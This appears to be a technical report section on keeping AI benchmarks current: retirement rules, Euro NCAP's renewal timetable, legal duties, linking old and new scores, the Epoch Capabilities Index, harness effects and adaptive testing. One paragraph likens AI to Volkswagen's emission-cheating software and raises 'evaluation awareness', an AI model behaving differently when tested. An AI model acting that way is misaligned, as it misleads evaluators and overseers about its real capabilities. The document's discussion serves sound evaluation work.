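Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide from the start when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Maintainers would monitor whether scores still separate the leading models, as well as whether the best score is still rising. Such a rule makes it harder to keep or drop a test based on whether its results are flattering. OpenAI had good reasons to abandon SWE-bench Verified, but it decided to do so after its audit and while its own models were competing on the benchmark.

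A retirement rule has to specify the calculation as well as the threshold. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question in their saturation index, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same category. Most benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring category, but that could still be enough to trigger retirement. One clear rule would be to stop ranking the leading models on a benchmark if a standard 95% test could not separate the first from the fifth in two successive quarters.

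Maintainers should also watch for results that depend increasingly on how they analyse the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes this happening as its task suite saturated. This dependence is a useful warning because it can appear while the headline number is still rising.

The right time to retire a test depends on the conclusion it supports. If a developer uses the test to rule out a capability, waiting until the top scores are indistinguishable is too late, because the test can no longer serve that purpose once a single model passes. It would be safer to have a replacement ready when the best model solves about a third of the tasks. At the average pace of progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score would rise from 33% to 88% in about six months, which leaves little time to design a new test.

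A test that can no longer rank models can still catch regressions, which are losses of abilities that earlier versions had. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends moving tests with high pass rates into a suite that developers run regularly for this purpose. Easy tasks make small drops easier to detect. If a new model solved 90% of METR's 82 shortest tasks instead of 98%, the drop would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is enough to justify an investigation. Contamination can still hide a regression, because a model that has memorized the answers may keep its score after losing the skill.

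### Euro NCAP's timetable

Euro NCAP, a car-safety organisation founded in 1997, shows how scheduled renewal can work. It crash-tests new cars, assesses their safety technology and awards up to five stars. It introduces stricter or broader requirements every three years, with updates planned for 2026, 2029 and 2032, and publishes its plans well in advance so carmakers can design for them.

Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars for safety in 2005. It tested the car again in 2017, when Fiat was still selling it, and gave it zero. The car was as safe as before, but the requirements had risen and newer cars had better protection and driver assistance. A safety rating therefore means little without its date. Evaluators should likewise report the test version with AI scores.

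A public timetable for updating tests would help AI evaluation because it would make awkward revisions harder to postpone. OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had no such timetable and never re-estimated the model in its stress test. A three-year interval between updates would be far too long for AI, though. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

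A carmaker that designs for a realistic, published crash test will usually make a safer car, but an AI developer that trains on published questions may teach a model little more than the answers. AI testers could announce when a test will be revised and which skills the new version will cover, but they would need to keep the questions secret.

Euro NCAP can use accident records to check which dangers its tests should cover, but nobody has comparable records for the worst harms that AI might cause. Software, unlike a car body, can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that reduced their emissions when it detected official test conditions. A revised test for AI models therefore has to deal with evaluation awareness as well as greater ability.

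### Who has to keep AI tests current?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty, requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The requirements that tests be standardised and state of the art can conflict, because models may saturate a test in less time than it takes to agree on a standard.

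Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". They must also update their reports to the EU's AI Office when developments seriously undermine the validity of earlier evaluations, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A signatory that kept using a saturated test to rule out a dangerous capability would probably break these commitments. But the Code doesn't set a score at which a test becomes too easy, and even the best available test may be inadequate.

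Developers' own frameworks are easier to change. Anthropic introduced a new version of its policy in the same month that Opus 4.6 reached the limits of its tests for automated research. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to "review and, as appropriate, update" it at least once a year, but lets them choose the tests.

Illinois SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. How much they help keep tests current will depend on whether auditors examine the tests themselves. An auditor who checks only that a developer followed its framework could approve a test that every new model passes. This matters because, if models' time horizons keep doubling at METR's latest rate, they would be more than ten times as long at the start of 2028 as in November 2026.

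These duties apply to AI developers, but universities, non-profits and testing companies maintain many of the benchmarks that developers use. Those organisations generally have no legal duty to update a public benchmark, even when a developer still cites it as evidence of safety.

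## Comparing scores across old and new tests

When a harder test replaces an old one, scores start again near the bottom, so a chart that joined the two series would show a drop in ability that never happened. Smaller revisions can also mislead people. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index and occasionally changes the mix. The table gives three models' scores on version 4.1.1, as listed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and on a later version, from Artificial Analysis (2026).

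| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |

Someone who compared Sol's old score with Astra's new one would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse. Subtracting a fixed number from the old scores would not solve the problem, because the revision lowered Sol's score by about 14 points and Astra's by only about 8. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, although neither model had changed.

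### Linking through shared tasks or shared models

Linking puts two tests on one scale. Testers can keep some of the old tasks in the new test and use them as a fixed reference. This works only if those tasks stay equally hard. If they leak into training data, newer models will do better on them, and the linked scores will overstate those models' ability.

Testers can also give both tests to the same models. This is easier with AI than with students, because a released model does not get tired or learn from the first test. Testers then convert each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. On the success curve, the log-odds equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. Suppose models A, B and C take both tests, and a newer model, D, takes only the new one.

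| Model | Old test | Log-odds | New test | Log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 1 | 12% | −2 | 3 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 27% | −1 | 3 |
| C | 95% | 3 | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| D | About 99% (predicted) | 4.5 (predicted) | 82% | 1.5 | 3 (assumed) |

Models A and B each score 61 percentage points lower on the new test than on the old one, while C scores only 45 points lower. In log-odds, all three scores fall by 3, so the new test is three units harder. Model D's score of 1.5 on the new test is therefore equivalent to 4.5 on the old one, or about 99%. D would lead C by only four percentage points on the old test, compared with 32 on the new one.

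Real results are noisier than this example. If each test had 100 independent questions, the average shift would have a standard error of about 0.25. Adding the uncertainty in D's own score gives a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 5.2 for its place on the old scale. Errors also build up when testers link several generations of tests in sequence. Four links would have a combined standard error of about 0.5.

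Some errors do not shrink with more questions. If models A, B and C had seen the old questions in training, their old scores would be too high. The new test would then look harder than it is, and D would get too much credit. Testers can look for such problems by checking whether the shift is roughly the same for every model that took both tests.

### Why the new test has to arrive early

A link can be no more reliable than the shared models' scores, and log-odds are very unstable near 0% and 100%. A model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly has log-odds of 3.9. One more correct answer raises this to 4.6, and a perfect score makes it infinite, so a single lucky answer can move the link by 0.7 or make it impossible to calculate.

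According to noze, Astra scored 100% on the original version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The new version is harder for Astra, but the two scores are not enough to measure how much harder, because Astra might also have scored 100% on a considerably harder version of the old test.

The best models for linking the two tests score between about 12% and 88% on both. In the example, where the new test is three units harder, only models between 1 and 2 on the old scale meet this condition. Model C is slightly too strong. If the new test were more than four units harder, no model would meet the condition, and testers would need a third test of intermediate difficulty.

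Test makers should release a new test while the best models still score in the middle range of the old one. If they wait until the old test is saturated, they can still try to link the two sets of scores by running older models on both tests. But developers withdraw old models, and older models will often score near zero on a test written to challenge the newest ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

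The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose Anthropic version METR used to measure the company's progress, links dozens of benchmarks at once. Epoch AI described the method in a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, which it wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind and with that company's funding. The method adds a slope to the success curve, so a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

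C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a program to adjust every C, D and α together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The program used no information about release dates or computing power, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rose steadily over time.

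The fit alone does not determine the scale. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

A benchmark's slope shows how long it can stay useful. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would go from 12% to 88% in about 16 months on ARC-AGI and three and a half years on WeirdML. WeirdML can stay useful longer, but it separates models of similar ability less sharply.

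Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which guards against instability near the floor and ceiling. But few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Epoch thinks the method overestimates the benchmark's difficulty.

Two indices that use the same formula can still be incomparable if their data overlap too little. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index adds many internal benchmarks to Epoch's public data. Too few scores connect the two collections, so equal scores on the two indices do not mean the same thing.

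### Why past scores move

Because the program fits all the scores together, new results can slightly shift an old model's ECI even if nobody has tested it again, as Epoch AI warns. An early edition of the index gave GPT-5 nano 138.8 at its high reasoning setting (Epoch AI listed each setting separately), and the September 2026 table gives it 141.1. The 2.3-point difference equals about two months of progress at the frontier, though part of it may come from the change in how Epoch AI lists and fits the models. Anyone quoting an ECI score should therefore give the date of the edition.

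The choice of data can affect a trend more than it affects individual scores. The main analysis in Epoch's paper used results from 2023 onwards. When the researchers added about 100 older entries, GPT-5's estimated capability fell only from 2.65 to 2.61 on the paper's scale, but the estimated rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Much of the fall in the rate is probably due to slower progress in the earlier years, because a single straight line averages the earlier and later years together.

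The index supports some comparisons much better than others. In the September table, Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9. The difference is about three weeks of progress, and the intervals overlap almost completely, so the table doesn't justify ranking one above the other. Both models are clearly ahead of OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, which is at 142.7.

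Changes in the speed of progress are harder to establish than progress itself. Epoch estimated that capabilities had risen 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But when the researchers ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

The claim that equal steps on the scale mean equal gains also depends on the assumed curve. The researchers tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve. The two agree fairly closely in the middle of a benchmark's range and differ most near the ends. This is another reason to rely on benchmarks that models have not yet saturated.

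### Is there one underlying ability?

The ECI gives each model a single number, which assumes that a model good at one kind of task will be about as good at the others. Epoch AI found that scores on 17 benchmarks do tend to rise together, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

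These correlations do not prove that a single ability produces the scores. Among children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period.

Kearns tested a related explanation, that the dominant factor in benchmark scores mostly reflects model size. The thesis compares three statistical models on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available language models. The first estimates hidden abilities without accounting for size. The second predicts scores from general trends in scale but doesn't account for measurement error. In Kearns's own model, size influences several separate abilities, which then influence the scores, with some measurement error.

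When Kearns separated size from ability in this way, the dominant factor disappeared. The new model also explained the scores more simply than the first and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than the second. This is good evidence that a single factor can hide several abilities. But the result comes from open models on one leaderboard and may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Repeating the analysis on those models would also be hard, because their developers rarely publish model sizes.

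Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number predicts most scores well. The largest remaining pattern is a second dimension that separates models that are strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms the pattern for coding, but the gap in mathematics may be closing. It was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

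Researchers still disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single factor in Ilić's work with the three that Burnell and colleagues found. The number researchers find depends partly on which tests and models they include, since factor analysis cannot find an ability that none of the tests measure.

For linking, the number matters most when the old and new tests cover different subjects. If testers linked a coding test to a mathematics test using only Claude models, the mathematics test would look harder than it is for other models, so they should use models from several developers. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. These indices are more useful than the general index for judging a particular risk, because a model with an ordinary overall score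 could still be unusually good at breaking into computers.

The single number is therefore a reasonable summary of broad progress over several years, but it is weak evidence about which of two similar models is better at a given job and cannot rule out a specific dangerous capability.

### One model under two harnesses

A change of harness can make old and new scores incomparable even when the tasks stay the same. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores among results at six levels of reasoning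 effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two headline figures, although they also come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points. Runs at maximum effort also cost less with it, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

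Readers can use the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models on the Standard harness, but it does not show that the remaining games were beyond Astra's ability. The 99.9% score shows that Astra can play these games very well with its developer's memory features. It is more relevant to someone who will use the model with those features, or who wants to know whether it has a certain ability at all. But readers cannot use it to rank Astra against models that ran without those features.

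Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how this comparison spread. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

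Testers cannot correct for a change of harness with a fixed multiplier. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled Sol's scores. Astra's score at maximum effort rose only 1.6-fold, partly because it could not exceed 100%. To link the two harnesses, testers would have to treat them as two tests and run several models on both. Astra would be a poor choice because it scores close to the maximum on the Provider Adapter harness at every effort level.

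### Adaptive testing

Once testers know how difficult each question is, they do not have to give every model the same ones. An adaptive test starts with a question of medium difficulty, then gives a harder one after a correct answer or an easier one after a mistake. It re-estimates the model's ability after each answer and stops when the estimate is precise enough. The GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, adapts to students in a similar way.

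A tester needs fewer questions when they skip those that the model will almost certainly get right or wrong. The table shows how many questions are needed to measure ability with a standard error of 0.3 units, if the success curve is accurate.

| Questions used | Number needed |
|---|---|
| All at the model's level | 45 |
| Spread evenly from four units too easy to four units too hard | 93 |
| All four units too easy | About 630 |

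An adaptive test needs slightly more than 45 questions, because it first has to estimate the model's level. That is about half as many as a test with a wide, even spread of difficulty needs, and less than a tenth as many as a test that the model has nearly saturated.

Adaptive testing can reduce the cost of a test much less than it reduces the number of questions. In METR's suite, the tasks near a strong model's level are the longest and most expensive. An adaptive test could skip most of the shortest tasks, but those cost little to run. Adaptive testing also needs results for individual questions, which many benchmarks do not publish. This is partly why Epoch AI used whole-benchmark averages.

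Since each model answers different questions, any error in the estimated difficulties can make a comparison unfair. The method also assumes that ability can be measured on a single scale. A model that is good at algebra and bad at geometry could get a different result depending on which questions the program chose, so a test that covers both should set a minimum number of questions for each.

Adaptive testing cannot raise a test's ceiling. If the hardest questions available are four units too easy for a new model, the program can only choose from those, and the tester will still need about 630 of them.
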